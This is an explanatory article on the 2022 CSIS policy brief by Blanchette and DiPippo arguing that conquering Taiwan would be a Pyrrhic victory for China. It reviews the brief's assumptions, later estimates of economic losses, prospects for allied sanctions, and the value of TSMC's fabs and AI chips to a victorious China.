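# The 2022 CSIS Study "Reunification with Taiwan through Force Would Be a Pyrrhic Victory for China"

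## What is the study, and how did its authors reach their conclusion?

*"Reunification" with Taiwan through Force Would Be a Pyrrhic Victory for China* is a short policy brief by Jude Blanchette and Gerard DiPippo, published in November 2022 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a nonprofit research organisation in Washington. They argue that China could successfully invade Taiwan but in doing so sacrifice its larger ambition of becoming a comprehensive global power. The title refers to this outcome, since a Pyrrhic victory is one in which the winner loses more than it gains. At the time, Blanchette held the CSIS chair in China studies and DiPippo was a senior fellow in its economics programme. CSIS paid for the work from its general funds, without a dedicated sponsor.

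Taiwan lies about 160 kilometres off the Chinese coast. *Taiwan matters* (2026), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes it as a democracy of 23 million people astride one of the world's main trade corridors. Its status has been disputed since 1949, when China's nationalist government lost the mainland to the Communists and withdrew to the island. The Chinese Communist Party regards Taiwan as a breakaway province and has never renounced taking it by force. The United States has diplomatic relations with Beijing but not with Taipei. It supplies Taiwan with arms under a 1979 law but has no formal duty to defend the island, and its official policy leaves open whether it would.

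Taiwan is also the centre of advanced chipmaking, chiefly because of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest maker of chips that other firms design. Demand for Taiwanese chips and electronics has recently shifted the island's trade away from the mainland. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), reported that Taiwan's goods exports to the United States had overtaken those to China for the first time in over two decades. The "silicon shield" is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack, because an invader would cut off its own supply and other countries would have a reason to come to Taiwan's aid. Blanchette and DiPippo argue more broadly that interrupted shipping, capital flight and sanctions would hurt China even if Taiwan made no chips.

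### The debate in 2022

Talk of an invasion was common when the study was written. *The First Battle of the Next War*, a CSIS wargame report (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham 2023), collects the warnings of the period. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then head of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, told Congress that the threat could materialize within six years. When Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei in the summer of 2022, China responded with military demonstrations around the island. That October the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, told a party congress that China would never promise to renounce force. But most of the 64 American experts whose survey answers appear in CSIS's *Are Washington and Beijing on a Collision Course over Taiwan?* thought China was willing to wait.

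Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and the sanctions that followed, gave the debate a current example. In *Chapter 4 Taiwan* (2022), the congressional commission treated the war as a case study of what China might face and suggested that Chinese leaders would pay close attention to softening the effect of sanctions.

Blanchette and DiPippo thought the existing literature was lopsided. Analysts had written at length about how the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, might cross the strait. In Blanchette and DiPippo's view, nearly all of them ignored the economic and diplomatic damage China would suffer, or credited it with gains it could not realistically make. The study lists possible motives for an attack (old territorial claims, Xi's legacy, alarm at US-Taiwan defence ties, a Taiwanese declaration of independence) but does not try to settle whether or when one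 will come. It focuses on the damage an attack would do to China.

### A scenario in three phases

Their method is to fix how the war ends, and then to ask what governments, firms, investors and ordinary people would probably do at each stage. They hold four things constant:

1. The PLA uses lethal force by air, land and sea to defeat Taiwan's military and remove its civilian leaders.
2. US forces intervene, but in a limited way, and fail to stop the invasion.
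3. Nobody uses nuclear weapons.
4. The PLA wins.

The authors present these as simplifications and not as forecasts, and they deliberately leave the type of invasion vague.

The scenario begins before the attack. China's preparations would be partly visible, including stockpiles of munitions, a freeze on discharging soldiers, and harsher propaganda. The US government would warn the world and plan with a few close allies, most likely Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom. Most other governments would hesitate, as some did before the invasion of Ukraine, because precautions are expensive and the signs would be ambiguous. Investors who hold Chinese shares and bonds would sell first, pushing down the renminbi. Companies that own factories in China would mostly wait, since moving a supply chain is expensive and the crisis might pass.

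Once fighting began, shipping companies would avoid the strait and nearby ports, insurers would raise their premiums, and foreign firms would try to get their staff out. Chinese savers and foreign investors would rush to move money before sanctions trapped it, while China's central bank tightened its controls and intervened to hold up the currency. The authors expect the United States to impose some sanctions in any scenario and severe ones if US forces fight, because American voters would not tolerate normal trade with China after even a small number of US casualties. Allies would then follow under American pressure, since Europe's economic and security ties to the United States are far deeper than its ties to China.

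The authors depart furthest from the military literature in describing the aftermath. China would have to police and rebuild a damaged island with a hostile population. Western sanctions and export controls (rules that forbid selling particular technologies to a country or firm) would last for months or perhaps years. Foreign companies would keep less money in China because they expected less growth there and feared confiscation. Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Vietnam and the Philippines would arm themselves, while most developing countries would try to stay neutral. Xi would gain popularity at home at first, then lose it as the costs mounted and the police state grew. In *How to Deter a War for Taiwan*, an interview published by the newsletter ChinaTalk, Blanchette complained that people think the day of the invasion is the hard part, when governing the island afterward is harder.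 He wanted someone to write a full study of what an occupation would look like.

Each of these steps rests on a judgement about incentives, sometimes with a statistic to indicate scale or a precedent as support. The authors use the Russian precedent selectively. They cite the speed of the 2022 sanctions as a sign that a coalition could form quickly against China, but they reject the war as a guide to the economic damage because Russia's economy is far smaller, its key exports kept flowing and Western forces stayed out. The difference in size also makes a quick coalition less certain, since governments that agreed to sanction Russia might balk at the economic losses from sanctioning an economy about ten times as large.

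### The assumptions that carry the argument

Blanchette and DiPippo assume that China wins in order to estimate the least damage an invasion would do to it. If an invasion ruins China's prospects even when the PLA performs well and the American response is restrained, then a longer war or a defeat should be worse. This reasoning holds for any war that resembles their scenario but goes less smoothly for China. It does not cover a war that goes much more smoothly, because only their military assumptions, not their political ones, are generous to China.

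DiPippo named three core assumptions in a conversation that Schneider (2023), the host of ChinaTalk, recorded with both authors in mid-December 2022. Welch and Schneider (2023) printed the first part in *War for Taiwan* in February 2023. The assumptions were that Taiwan would resist with some credibility, even if it lost; that the US government would have the skill and intent to organise its allies, at least for economic measures; and that US forces would fight. He called the assumption that US forces would fight probably the most controversial. It matters because he expected thousands of American casualties, possibly tens of thousands, and public fury that no economic calculation would restrain. The brief describes both Taiwanese resistance and American military involvement as probable but not certain.

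Without these assumptions, the expected harm to China is smaller. Blanchette described a success that would do China little harm, in which its forces strike fast with no visible build-up, eliminate the leadership in Taipei and meet almost no resistance, and the rest of the world barely reacts. He thought this possible but improbable. He also described a case in which enough governments accept a Chinese claim of self-defence, for instance after a supposed Taiwanese attack on a Chinese destroyer. The authors expect any conflict that China starts to damage its trade, financial markets and currency at once, even if American forces stay out.

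Schneider pressed this point in the comments he added to a reprint of the brief, *War for Taiwan: What Happens After*. He agreed with most of the brief but thought China might avoid disaster if it took Taiwan unopposed, before other countries could respond. Severe sanctions would take whole percentage points off the gross domestic product (GDP) of the countries that imposed them. He thought Ukraine had embarrassed other governments into acting by holding out for the first few days of the invasion, and that a Taiwanese army that collapsed at once might get no such support. He added that a future isolationist president could keep the United States out altogether.

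The authors think Taiwan would probably resist and the United States would probably intervene. Expecting no resistance, they write in the brief, requires "a bleak view of Taiwan's civil society". Expecting the United States to stay out requires imagining a Chinese operation that is extremely quick and effective and also spares US forces in the region. In the conversation, Schneider asked whether leaders in Beijing might hope for a repeat of 1989, when sanctions over the Tiananmen killings did not derail China's opening to the world. Blanchette replied that Tiananmen had been a purely domestic event, while foreigners do not see Taiwan as a domestic matter, and that Americans had become more willing to make sacrifices in a confrontation with China.

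All this is plausible, but it does not fully answer the objection. Schneider asked what would happen if Taiwan collapsed, and the authors reply that it probably would not, without estimating the probability. The brief gives little evidence that ruinous sanctions would still follow a sudden collapse, which matters to readers who think one is more likely than the authors do.

### What the brief leaves out

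The brief contains no economic model and no original estimate of the war's effect on China's GDP. The GDP range its authors quote comes from a 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, another American research organisation. DiPippo explained that nobody had estimated the loss well, partly because such a war lies far outside the historical record that economists use to build their models. It is also easy to assume by mistake that prices stay fixed, when a war would bring price spikes and rationing. Blanchette called the analysis "a stylized thought exercise, not a prediction of the future".

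The brief also does not analyse a blockade, in which China would stop ships and aircraft from reaching Taiwan without landing troops, or an invasion that fails. These omissions matter because the brief tries to establish the least harm China would suffer. A defeat would add humiliation to the economic losses, and Schneider, who asked for a sequel on a lost war or a failed blockade, thought it could threaten the regime. But a blockade that China called off after a few weeks might well harm it less than the successful invasion in the brief. Other researchers have since studied both cases. CSIS ran 26 iterations of a blockade wargame for *Lights Out?* The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* examines the damage to China's economy, military, social stability and international position in two scenarios. The first is a skirmish that grows into a blockade of several weeks, and the second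 is a major war, which Wuthnow's *China's Use of Force on Taiwan* describes as ending in a failed invasion.

### The CSIS wargame of January 2023

The brief is separate from the wargame report that CSIS published two months later, which also uses the phrase "pyrrhic victory" but applies it to an American victory. For that report, Cancian and colleagues simulated a Chinese landing in 2026 and ran the game 24 times, with combat rules derived from past amphibious campaigns and data on weapons. In most runs, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated the invasion. Across the three runs that used the most likely assumptions, the United States lost an average of 270 combat aircraft and 17 ships, including two aircraft carriers in each run, and China lost 138 ships. Cancian and colleagues warn that the United States might win such a war and still suffer more than China in the long run.

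Cancian and colleagues judged each run of their wargame only by whether Taiwan kept its autonomy. They left economic damage out of the scoring, a gap Blanchette and DiPippo had complained of. Blanchette and DiPippo's brief, in turn, describes the consequences of a Chinese victory, which Cancian and colleagues had trouble producing. Late American mobilisation improved China's position but never gave it a clear win. China prevailed in only two scenarios. In one, the United States stayed out. The designers built the other, named Ragnarok, to find out what China would need to defeat US forces. Japan had to remain strictly neutral, so that American fighters could not use their bases there, and American bombers had to be out of action.

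## What would the war cost China, and do the figures hold up?

Most of the brief's figures measure how much trade or output a war would put at risk, rather than how much of it China would lose. The only estimate of China's own loss is RAND's figure of 25 to 35% of GDP, which comes from a different scenario.

### Where the losses would come from

The losses would begin with shipping. Chinese ports handled roughly 40% of the volume at the world's 100 largest ports in 2020, and six of China's largest ports are near Taiwan. Nearly half of the global container fleet passes through the Taiwan Strait. CSIS estimated that a complete halt in China's trade would cost $2.6 trillion of value added in global trade, or 3% of world GDP, a loss shared by China and its trading partners. The estimate uses peacetime prices and covers only the first-order effect on trade, so it excludes later losses, such as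 those from a foreign factory that closes because it can't get a Chinese part.

The brief measures traffic in the strait mostly by number of ships. CSIS's *Troubled Straits*, a 2026 report on South China Sea shipping lanes, measures it by value and by country. Nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade went through the strait in 2024, including 33% of China's imports and 16% of its exports. (CSIS's earlier *Disruptions to Trade in the Taiwan Strait Would Severely Impact China's Economy* estimated $1.4 trillion for 2022.) China relies on the strait more for imports than for exports, since its oil, coal, gas and metal ores arrive that way. Its southern factories also ship goods through the strait to Shanghai and Tianjin, and sending them from Guangzhou to Tianjin by road can cost about three times as much.

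Still, closing the strait would not end $1.3 trillion of trade, because ships bound for China from outside the region could sail east of Taiwan and come in through Japan's outlying islands, at the risk of interception. When attacks in the Red Sea pushed ships around Africa, the voyage from Europe to the Arabian Sea lengthened from 19 days to 34, but the goods arrived. A war that closed the ports themselves would be worse for China.

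The factories behind those ports are also at risk. Guangdong, Fujian and Zhejiang, the three provinces nearest Taiwan, produce 22% of China's GDP and have 17% of its population. Blanchette and DiPippo expect companies near the coast to stop work to protect their staff, even if they still have supplies. If output in the three provinces fell by a quarter for a year, the direct loss would be about 5.5% of national GDP. Inland provinces would lose output too, because they trade parts with the coast and would run short of chips. Roughly 60% of Taiwan's chip exports go to China, where factories build them into electronics for export.

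The brief gives no figure for capital flight. *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, published by the consultancy Rhodium Group in December 2022, gives an idea of the sums. Foreigners held over $1 trillion of bonds and shares inside China in mid-2022, and more than $775 billion of Chinese shares listed in the United States. Russian shares had fallen nearly 30% from their peak by the day Russia invaded Ukraine. Blanchette and DiPippo think the illicit routes around China's capital controls are narrow, so much Chinese money would stay in the country. These sums do not translate into a GDP loss, because a fall in share prices makes investors poorer without directly reducing what the economy produces.

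The brief relies more on sanctions than on any other channel of economic harm. It uses the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, as a stand-in for the US alliance network. In 2021 the G7's combined GDP was 65% larger than China's, even at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for China's lower prices and so makes its economy look bigger. The G7 also bought 41% of China's exports. A loss of equal size would therefore be about 1.65 times as large relative to China's GDP as to the G7's, provided that the G7 acted together and shared the burden. Sanctions on China's major banks would also disrupt its trade with neutral countries, which would still rely on the dollar system for that trade.

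According to the brief, the most lasting harm to China would come after the fighting, from the loss of foreign investment and Western technology. China would keep buying commodities from developing countries, but its hope of becoming a high-income country would fade. The brief gives no estimates of this long-term harm, although its claim that the victory would be Pyrrhic depends on it.

### A worked example: exports to the G7

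A short calculation shows what the 41% figure can and cannot establish. If exports equal about 20% of China's GDP and the G7 buys 41% of them, then:

0.20 × 0.41 = 0.082

Exports worth about 8% of GDP are thus exposed to a complete G7 embargo.

This overstates the direct loss, because the price of an export includes the cost of imported parts. When a factory in Shenzhen puts a Taiwanese chip in a phone, China's GDP includes the assembly but not the chip. If imported parts made up a fifth of the value of these exports, the value added in China would be about 6.6% of GDP. Exporters would also sell some of the goods to other buyers, or ship them to the G7 through third countries.

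But the calculation covers only one way a war would hurt China's economy. A closed port stops exports to Brazil as well as to Germany, along with the imported fuel and parts that factories need. A bank without access to dollars cannot easily finance trade with anyone. Workers who lose their jobs spend less at home. Because it leaves out these losses, the 8 percent figure is a poor estimate of the cost of a war, though it is a fair first guess at what an embargo would put at risk.

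### RAND's 25 to 35%

The larger figure comes from *War with China*, a 2016 RAND study by Gompert, Cevallos and Garafola, which estimated that a year-long war would reduce China's GDP by 25 to 35% and US GDP by 5 to 10%. They expected China to lose far more because much of the western Pacific would become a war zone, cutting China's trade with the region and the rest of the world. They considered the loss of seaborne energy supplies especially damaging.

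Blanchette and DiPippo say the range leaves out global supply chains, sanctions, damage to infrastructure and cyberattacks. In the conversation with ChinaTalk, DiPippo added that the work "wasn't really econometric" and used data almost a decade old. A reviewer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argued that the gap between the two countries was probably narrower than RAND assumed. Unrestrained cyberwar, the reviewer wrote, would hurt the United States more because its productivity depends more on advanced technology.

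According to the brief, the ratio of damage had also moved somewhat in China's favour since 2016, while the total cost could be considerably higher. Gompert and his co-authors considered a long, severe war, whereas the brief assumes limited American intervention and a fairly smooth Chinese victory. The RAND range is therefore not an estimate of what the brief's scenario would cost, although readers can easily mistake it for one.

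### The later estimates

Rhodium Group studied a blockade that halts all of Taiwan's trade, and left out sanctions and military escalation. Its total has three main parts:

- about $565 billion of trade with Taiwan, excluding electronics and vehicles to avoid double counting;
- up to $1.6 trillion of annual revenue at companies that need Taiwanese chips;
- more than $270 billion of trade with China, which would suffer as nervous banks stopped financing shipments.

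Together they come to about $2.4 trillion, which Rhodium Group describes as "well over two trillion dollars" of activity at risk. Rhodium explicitly says this is not a loss of GDP. The parts also measure different things, since company revenue includes the cost of inputs and the $565 billion does not. The total roughly indicates the scale of disruption worldwide and does not separate out China's share.

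Economists at Bloomberg, the financial news company, estimated in January 2024 that a war between the United States and China would cost about $10 trillion in the first year, or 10.2% of world GDP. China would lose 16.7% of its GDP and the United States 6.7%. The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan* reprints these results. The economists assumed that any industry that uses chips would have to cut its output in line with the reduced supply, then traced the effect on other industries, such as the metal producers that sell to carmakers. They used a trade model to add tariffs and other barriers as a stand-in for sanctions, and a financial model to add a market panic.

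Bloomberg Economics (2026) repeated the exercise in February with newer data. Its estimate of the world's loss was similar, at $10.6 trillion or 9.6% of GDP, but its estimate for China had fallen to 11%. In June, *The EU has a US$2 trillion Taiwan problem* (Leonard, 2026) reported another set of Bloomberg figures, in which world GDP would fall by more than 8% and Germany's by about 14%. Germany's loss would be roughly twice America's or China's, which puts China's at about 7%.

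| Estimate | Scenario | China's GDP | US GDP | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gompert and colleagues, 2016 | Year-long war, no sanctions | −25 to −35% | −5 to −10% | – |
| Rhodium Group, December 2022 | Blockade, no sanctions | – | – | Over $2 trillion at risk |
| Bloomberg, in The Day, January 2024 | War, allied sanctions | −16.7% | −6.7% | −10.2% |
| Bloomberg Economics, February 2026 | War, allied sanctions | −11% | −6.6% | −9.6% |
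| Bloomberg, in Leonard, June 2026 | War | About −7% | About −7% | More than −8% |

These few estimates are widely reused, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. For example, the German Marshall Fund's study of a failed Chinese attack takes its economic totals from Rhodium and Bloomberg, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

### Why Bloomberg's figure for China fell

Bloomberg's economists do not break down the drop from 16.7% to 11%, but a change in their assumptions about chip supply may be a cause. In the 2024 war scenario, the world loses Chinese, Japanese and South Korean chips as well as Taiwan's. Output falls by 85% in advanced electronics and by 62% in industries that use older chips, such as carmaking. In the 2026 version, China bans chip exports and keeps its chips for its own factories. Chinese manufacturers then face a 30% chip shortage, while production elsewhere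 falls by 75% in advanced electronics and 65% in other chip-using sectors.

The blockade results support this explanation. Bloomberg Economics also modelled a year-long blockade in both years and put China's loss at 8.9% each time. If newer data had driven the change, the blockade figure would probably have moved too. The cause is more likely specific to the war scenario, and the chip export ban is the most obvious candidate. A change in how the model combines shocks may also have contributed. In 2026 the economists counted only the larger of two losses to each industry, from missing chips or from missing export orders, which lowers the total.

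The further fall to about 7% in June is harder to explain. Leonard attributes Germany's exposure to its need for Taiwanese chips and Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. The February model left out shortages of critical minerals, so the June version may include them. Including them would raise Germany's loss but not lower China's. The same team's estimate for China fell by more than half in two and a half years, without a war to provide new evidence, so the estimates clearly depend on the choice of assumptions, and giving them to a decimal place overstates their precision.

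### Would China suffer most?

Blanchette and DiPippo conclude that China would still likely suffer the most, economically and diplomatically. Later estimates of first-year GDP losses contradict the economic claim. In February's war scenario, China loses 11%, about the same as the European Union (10.9%) but less than Taiwan (40%), South Korea (23%) and Japan (14.7%). By June, Germany's estimated loss also exceeded China's, and Leonard judged the EU more exposed than China.

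The brief's argument holds up better when China is compared with the United States alone. China's estimated loss was about two and a half times America's in the 2024 figures and 1.7 times in February 2026, but the two were roughly equal by June. The American estimate barely changed. *Troubled Straits* gives one reason to expect China to lose more than the United States, which is that only 3 to 4% of US trade passes through the strait.

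Bloomberg's model also leaves out much of what worried Blanchette and DiPippo. It assumes that neither country strikes the other's homeland, so it excludes damage to factories in places like Guangdong. It represents allied sanctions as 50% tariffs, which are far milder than cutting China's largest banks off from the dollar. It includes financial panic as a global shock but does not separately model people moving their savings out of China. Most importantly, it covers only one year, while Blanchette and DiPippo expect sanctions and lost investment to hold China back long after the war.

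Some of the omissions favour the United States instead. Bloomberg Economics warns that American losses could be larger if China cut off critical minerals, or if the loss of Taiwan's factories caused AI shares to crash. So the first-year figures can't show who would be worse off after a decade. They do show that China's neighbours and some of America's allies, the countries Washington would be asking to impose sanctions, could suffer more at first.

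### Would allies join the sanctions?

The G7's 41% share of China's exports matters only if its members act together. Blanchette and DiPippo expected them to if American forces were fighting, and Bloomberg's 2024 estimate used the same assumption. Evidence since then has made that assumption less certain.

The most direct test is *Whither the Coalition?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research organisation in Washington. Its researchers interviewed officials and experts from Germany, India and Singapore and held discussions about three kinds of crisis: intensified pressure short of war, a brief attack, and an invasion that draws in the United States for months. They concluded that a coalition "is not guaranteed" and that all three countries would find it extremely difficult to impose severe sanctions without strong American leadership. People in all three deeply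 doubted the Trump administration's commitment to Taiwan, and US tariffs and threats to allies' sovereignty had damaged trust.

Of Germany, Singapore and India, Germany matters most because it is the only one in the G7. It has close security ties with the United States, but its exporters depend heavily on China, and it is preoccupied with Russia. Singapore imposed sanctions on Russia but would prefer to stay out of a fight over Taiwan. India is hostile to China but buys far more from China than it sells there, so it has little trade to withhold. Countries would also quickly lose their willingness to join if Taiwan seemed to have started the crisis. "Reunification with Taiwan through Force Would Be a Pyrrhic Victory for China" predicts that Beijing would accuse Taiwan of doing so, but that Western capitals probably wouldn't believe it.

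EU sanctions also need agreement among 27 governments, and Leonard reports that Cyprus routinely vetoes any discussion of Taiwan because of its own territorial dispute with Turkey. In one exercise, European officials were confident they could cope if Taiwan's chip exports halved, but the delegates playing Taipei and Washington told them the United States would take all the remaining chips.

Another RAND study, *Economic Deterrence in a China Contingency* (Shatz, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), is less directly relevant to the brief. It found that Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom were highly unlikely to join sanctions in the three to six months before an expected attack without strong American pressure. The brief also predicts hesitation at that stage. If China did attack, Shatz and colleagues thought Britain could impose severe penalties if its allies agreed and pressed for them.

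Much of the large GDP loss in Germany and Japan would come from missing chips and disrupted shipping, which those countries would suffer whether or not they imposed sanctions. The totals therefore don't measure the effect of joining the sanctions. A government deciding whether to join would have to weigh the additional loss of trade with China, and China's retaliation, against the damage to its relations with Washington if it refused.

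The United States could also get part of the effect without formal allies. CNAS notes that foreign companies have a strong incentive to obey American sanctions, even when their own governments impose none, because they need access to dollars. A German bank might drop its Chinese clients while the German government was still debating sanctions. But CNAS expects broad compliance to require aggressive enforcement, which would mean threatening firms in friendly countries during a war.

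The brief's claim is therefore reasonable in its own scenario, where American troops are dying and Washington leads the response. It is much weaker if the United States stays out or its allies distrust it. China would still lose heavily in the first year, because its factories would run short of Taiwanese chips under any sanctions policy. The lasting exclusion from Western technology and investment, which would make the victory Pyrrhic, depends far more on whether other governments keep the restrictions in place.

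## Would China gain Taiwan's chip industry?

A victorious China might hope to recover some of these losses by taking over TSMC. If it controlled the fabs that make most of the world's leading-edge chips, a Western ban on selling it technology would hurt less, and other countries would have to buy from it. Blanchette and DiPippo think China would get almost none of this. Their argument takes up one paragraph of the CSIS brief and consists of six claims:

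1. Fighting or sabotage would severely damage the fabs.
2. If the fabs survived, China would have only a snapshot of TSMC's technology while the rest of the industry moved on.
3. China would have to win over TSMC's employees or force them to work.
4. Advanced economies would probably stop supplying chip designs and chipmaking machines, even if that cost them TSMC's output.
5. Foreign customers would no longer trust the Taiwanese fabs, even after reconstruction.
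6. TSMC's overseas plants might keep running, with help from employees who had escaped and perhaps under new owners.

China would need working fabs, cooperative staff and foreign supplies all at once to make leading-edge chips, so the conclusion can hold even if some of the six claims are wrong.

### Damaged fabs and unwilling staff

A chip factory can stop working without being hit directly. Its machines place patterns to within a few millionths of a millimetre and depend on steady power and filtered air, which a war would interrupt. Someone might also destroy the factories deliberately. According to Fortune's *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource* (2026), the US government has considered evacuating TSMC's engineers during an invasion or sending troops to protect the factories, and a US Army journal has advocated bombing the factories.

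Even people who want to deter China disagree about bombing the fabs. Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, warned that losing them would halt manufacturing around the world. McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, replied that an invasion would already have done enormous economic damage, and that Flournoy's objection implied buying advanced chips from occupied Taiwan. Nobody outside government knows whether Washington would order the bombing. It is safer to assume that the fabs would be damaged by accident, and that the extent of the damage would depend on how long Taiwan fought.

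Even if the fabs survived intact, China would need their staff to run them. Collins and Erickson (2023), in *Silicon Hegemon*, point out that forcing people to do a job well is much harder than forcing them to stop doing something. TSMC's employees might refuse to work for a company under Beijing's control, or quietly sabotage equipment. Even slight carelessness could ruin output, since a chip passes through hundreds of steps and an error in one can spoil it. Many Taiwanese executives are also US citizens, or have children who are.

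Collins and Erickson compare a seizure of TSMC to Nazi Germany's takeover of the Škoda arms works in Czechoslovakia, which went on producing weapons for Germany. Some of TSMC's engineers would probably keep working too, because people under occupation still need wages. It is hard to predict whether enough of them would work carefully enough.

### Why a fab cannot run alone

The claim about foreign supplies has the most support. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on leading-edge chips. Each machine fires a laser at tens of thousands of droplets of molten tin every second, which makes the tin give off EUV light. Mirrors direct the light onto a patterned mask and then onto a silicon wafer, where a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist records the pattern.

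Even if China captured a fab with its EUV lithography machines intact, it would struggle to keep them running. Tin slowly dirties the mirrors, and parts of the laser wear out. ASML's engineers normally handle this, using components from two German suppliers, TRUMPF for the light source and Zeiss for the optics. Without them, China could strip some machines to repair others, but output would fall with each machine it gave up. It would also run short of photoresist, which comes mainly from Japan and spoils within months, so a stockpile would not last. The machines might also never start, because ASML and TSMC can reportedly disable them remotely.

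Pham and Scholten (2026), in *The Chain of Peace*, base a broader argument on this dependence. If TSMC used only Taiwanese inputs, they write, an invasion would be tempting, because China could seize the fabs, run them and jump straight to the technological frontier. Imperial Japan could similarly get oil in the Second World War by capturing oil fields. But chipmaking needs materials, machines and software from many countries, and losing any one of them stops production. Pham and Scholten call this a "silicon testudo", after the formation in which Roman soldiers interlocked their shields.

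China could replace some of these inputs more easily than others. Chinese companies such as Huawei already design advanced chips, so a captured fab would have designs to work from, although the software that designers use is overwhelmingly American. EUV machines would be much harder to replace. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that a working Chinese version will not exist before 2030.

For the same reason, the brief may understate how much China would gain from TSMC's existing technology. China's chipmakers have no EUV machines, so even without further improvement, TSMC's process would be well ahead of any they can use for mass production. But China could make full use of it only while the captured machines kept running.

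### A takeover without an invasion

Collins and Erickson think China might still acquire the industry intact without invading. In their scenario, set in 2027, China holds months of live-fire exercises around Taiwan and orders ships to stop for inspection at Chinese ports. Shipping companies stay away, food and fuel run low, and the US Navy does not intervene. TSMC's market value falls from $700 billion to $300 billion. Chinese state companies then offer to buy 51% of its shares, and Beijing promises safe passage for Taiwan's trade if the company and the government accept.

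Collins and Erickson developed the argument in a longer report, whose text accompanies Franklin's *Coercive Annexation of Taiwan by the People's Republic of China* (2024). Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced chips, they write, so capturing it with little force could give China "a near-monopoly over one of the 21st century's most critical economic inputs". Beijing could then reserve the best chips for Chinese companies or attach political conditions to sales abroad. It would also gain expertise, which, unlike machines, does not wear out. They compare this gain to the United States' recruitment of more than 1,600 German specialists after 1945. The US Army estimated that those specialists advanced American rocketry by ten years.

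This scenario avoids the damage that Blanchette and DiPippo expect, because nobody fights over the fabs. It also casts doubt on their claim that other governments would cut off supplies. ASML and its Japanese counterparts obey American restrictions today because they would rather lose Chinese customers than anger Washington. If Washington had just let China close the sea lanes around Taiwan, the companies might fear it less. By cutting off the fabs, their governments would also cut off their own supply of chips. Collins and Erickson estimate that replacement fabs would take at least two to three years to build, and more realistically five. They note that Western governments hesitated to block Russian oil, which was about 10% of the world's crude supply, while TSMC had 55% of the market for contract chipmaking.

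Pham and Scholten's account of the supply chain answers part of this well. It shows that a near-monopoly on chip production would not make China independent, because foreign suppliers could still shut down a captured TSMC. Whether they would shut it down is a political question. Pham and Scholten warn that American tariff threats have strained relations with Europe, whose governments may set their own policy on chip exports.

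Still, cutting off a fab takes less cooperation than sanctioning a whole economy. Because every major input is necessary, the Netherlands could halt the most advanced production by itself, even if Japan kept sending chemicals. But a government acting alone would be blamed for a worldwide chip shortage, and China would offer it a great deal to give way.

Collins and Erickson call their scenario unlikely, and the purchase would be difficult. In 2023, American investors held 41% of the TSMC shares traded in Taiwan, so a buyer seeking 51% would need most of the other shareholders to sell. US authorities could also refuse to recognise a sale forced by China. The near-monopoly is therefore a risk mainly if Taiwan gives in and its partners accept the result. In the war the brief describes, governments would have much stronger reasons to withhold machines and parts.

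### Who would lose more in AI?

China might also benefit from the loss of Taiwan's fabs if the loss hurt the United States more than it hurt China. The brief does not discuss this possibility. It was published in the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, before AI chips had become so prominent in arguments about Taiwan.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's, and could give China a decisive advantage. This is because, they say, China spends as much on its own chipmaking each year as the entire CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American fabs. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, focus more on export controls. American AI companies rely on chips that Nvidia designs and TSMC makes in Taiwan. The controls have already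 cut off most of China's access to these chips, so an attack would mainly deprive the United States.

This argument is about relative loss, meaning how far a country falls behind its rival. In absolute terms, China would be much worse off than before. Taiwan sends 60% of its chip exports to China, where they supply an industry that, according to the brief, has accounted for nearly 40% of the world's consumer electronics exports since 2014. But phones and laptops use different chips from those that train large AI models, so these figures don't show who would fall behind in AI.

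A country can lose in absolute terms and still gain relative to a rival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that American companies install 100 units of new AI computing power a year, 90 of them from Taiwan, and Chinese companies install 20 units, 5 of them from Taiwan. If Taiwan's supply stops, American companies install 10 units a year and Chinese companies install 15. China installs less than before, but it goes from installing a fifth as much as the United States to installing 50% more.

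The example covers only new chips. Existing data centres would keep running, and Pham and Scholten put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing power at 74% and China's at about 15%, although the underlying data are uncertain. China would therefore start with about a fifth of America's computing power and would need years of faster growth to overtake it. It would have to do so during a deep recession, while importing fewer of the parts and machines that its own fabs need. Hendrycks and his co-authors do not consider these problems when they suggest that an invasion could reverse the West's advantage.

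Powers-Riggs and Bresnick are more cautious about whether AI would decide the matter. They consider Taiwan's status above all a political question for the Communist Party, which has staked its legitimacy on unification. Xi also has reasons to avoid a war soon. China's economy is fragile, with high youth unemployment and a distressed property sector. Corruption scandals and a lack of combat experience raise doubts about the PLA. It is also unclear whether Chinese leaders expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks) to arrive soon. They may think Americans exaggerate its importance, and China has concentrated on practical uses of AI such as robotics. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think the danger would come if Beijing concluded that it was falling irrevocably behind.

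### TSMC's plants in Arizona

The American loss would be smaller if TSMC could make the same chips elsewhere. Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reports that the company's first Arizona fab, which makes 4-nanometre chips, was increasing production and contributing to profits by July 2026. The second was due to receive its equipment at the end of 2026 and the third in September 2027. TSMC began building a fifth on 4 December. GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reports that the company aims to produce 3-nanometre chips, which use a newer manufacturing process, in volume at the second fab in the second half of 2027. TSMC's Taiwanese fabs were already mass-producing 3-nanometre chips in 2024.

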